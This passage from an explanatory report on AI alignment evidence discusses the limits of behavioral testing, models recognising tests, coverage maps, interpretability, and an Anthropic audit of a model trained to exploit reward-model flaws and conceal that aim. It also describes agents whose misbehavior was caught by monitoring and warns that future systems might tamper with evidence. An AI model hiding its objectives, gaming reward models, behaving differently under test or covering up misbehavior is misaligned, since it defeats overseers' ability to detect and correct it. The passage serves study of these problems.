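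For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report dates from August 2026, and the incidents that made Anthropic less certain show that arguments from past experience can change quickly.

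Good behavior is much stronger evidence for limited claims. If 3,000 varied attempts to make a model reveal a password all fail, the success rate of similar attempts is probably below 0.1%. This estimate doesn't assume that the model is aligned, or even that it has a consistent motivation. Santos-Grueiro accepts such conclusions and objects only to extending them beyond the kind of situation tested. A developer who wants to use a model for a narrow job, with limited access to other systems, may not need a broader claim.

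Finally, many failures are visible, which gives developers a chance to react. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in the models' written reasoning and in computer logs. In one, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and staff ended the run about two and a half hours later. If serious misbehavior usually follows milder forms of it, developers can find and correct many problems in time.

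That argument depends on misbehavior staying visible. Rein warns that future systems might tamper with the evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Known failures are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that left evidence.

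### Evidence beyond ordinary tests

Chip designers have long had to test devices with far too many possible states to check them all. One of their methods is to list the features that vary between situations, generate random tests for every combination, and count the tests that fall into each. In the library example, such a coverage map would have shown that the log contained no children with good cards.

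For the GitHub incident, the features could include which of three sources gave each instruction, whether the action can be undone, and whether the conflict comes early, in the middle or late in a task. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, so 1,800 tests would cover each one 100 times. A map is useful for finding gaps like the one in OpenAI's public test suite for the Model Spec, which has 47 prompts for the general principle about whose instructions take priority but none for the clause about authority that a user delegates to task materials. OpenAI says it tests agents' behavior internally, so its internal coverage may be better.

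A coverage map can include only the features that somebody thought of, and every new feature multiplies the number of combinations. Ten features with three values each give 59,049. Even a full map has a weakness if the model can recognise tests, because testers can't freely vary whether the model is in a test or in real use.

Testers, or other language models, can search for counterexamples without a list of features by trying to provoke bad behavior and following up on answers that come close to it. If the search makes a one-in-a-million fault appear once in 1,000 attempts, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding it, instead of 3 million. The queries that exposed the flawed email network worked similarly. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the search was poor. Prompts written to provoke a model may also look nothing like real use, which makes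 them easy for the model to recognise as tests.

Comparing training runs, as researchers did with the hundred copies of BERT, can show whether the training determines the behavior. Researchers can also change one thing between runs, as in the contrastive-belief test, which gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader wanted. Copies that agree may still share a mistake. Repeating a large model's full training is also extremely expensive, so researchers mostly repeat the later, cheaper stages.

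Examining a model's internals can distinguish between rules that give the same answers in every test, if the rules compute those answers differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends adding internal activity to the evidence that testers collect. In the dispute over the taxi models, such evidence overturned a conclusion that other researchers had drawn from one model's routes. But the taxi researchers had the true map to compare with the network. Alignment researchers have to decide which internal patterns would count as honesty or as a hidden aim, and a pattern that accompanies good behavior in tests may not produce it.

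### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

A good way to evaluate these methods is to give auditors a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by predicting what people would prefer. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

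The researchers first trained a language model on documents describing these flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited the flaws left out of the second step, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not.

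The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. In a later study, in which the auditors knew the objective, researchers examined eight techniques. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to keep the objective secret as the Assistant, but it could reveal the objective when writing as someone else.

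The result is encouraging for audits with full access, and it fits the argument that behavior alone is weak evidence. But with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could explain part of it. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, so a team could find the answer by reading them. If a model learned a bad objective purely from its rewards, its training data would contain no such documents. Because the only model tested had a hidden objective, the experiment also can't show how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

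Outside evaluators usually have the same limited access as the team that failed, but two organisations are trying to change this at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to work inside the company for four months and study models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests detect behavior such as deception. Both organisations announced their pilots in November 2026 and have not yet reported results.
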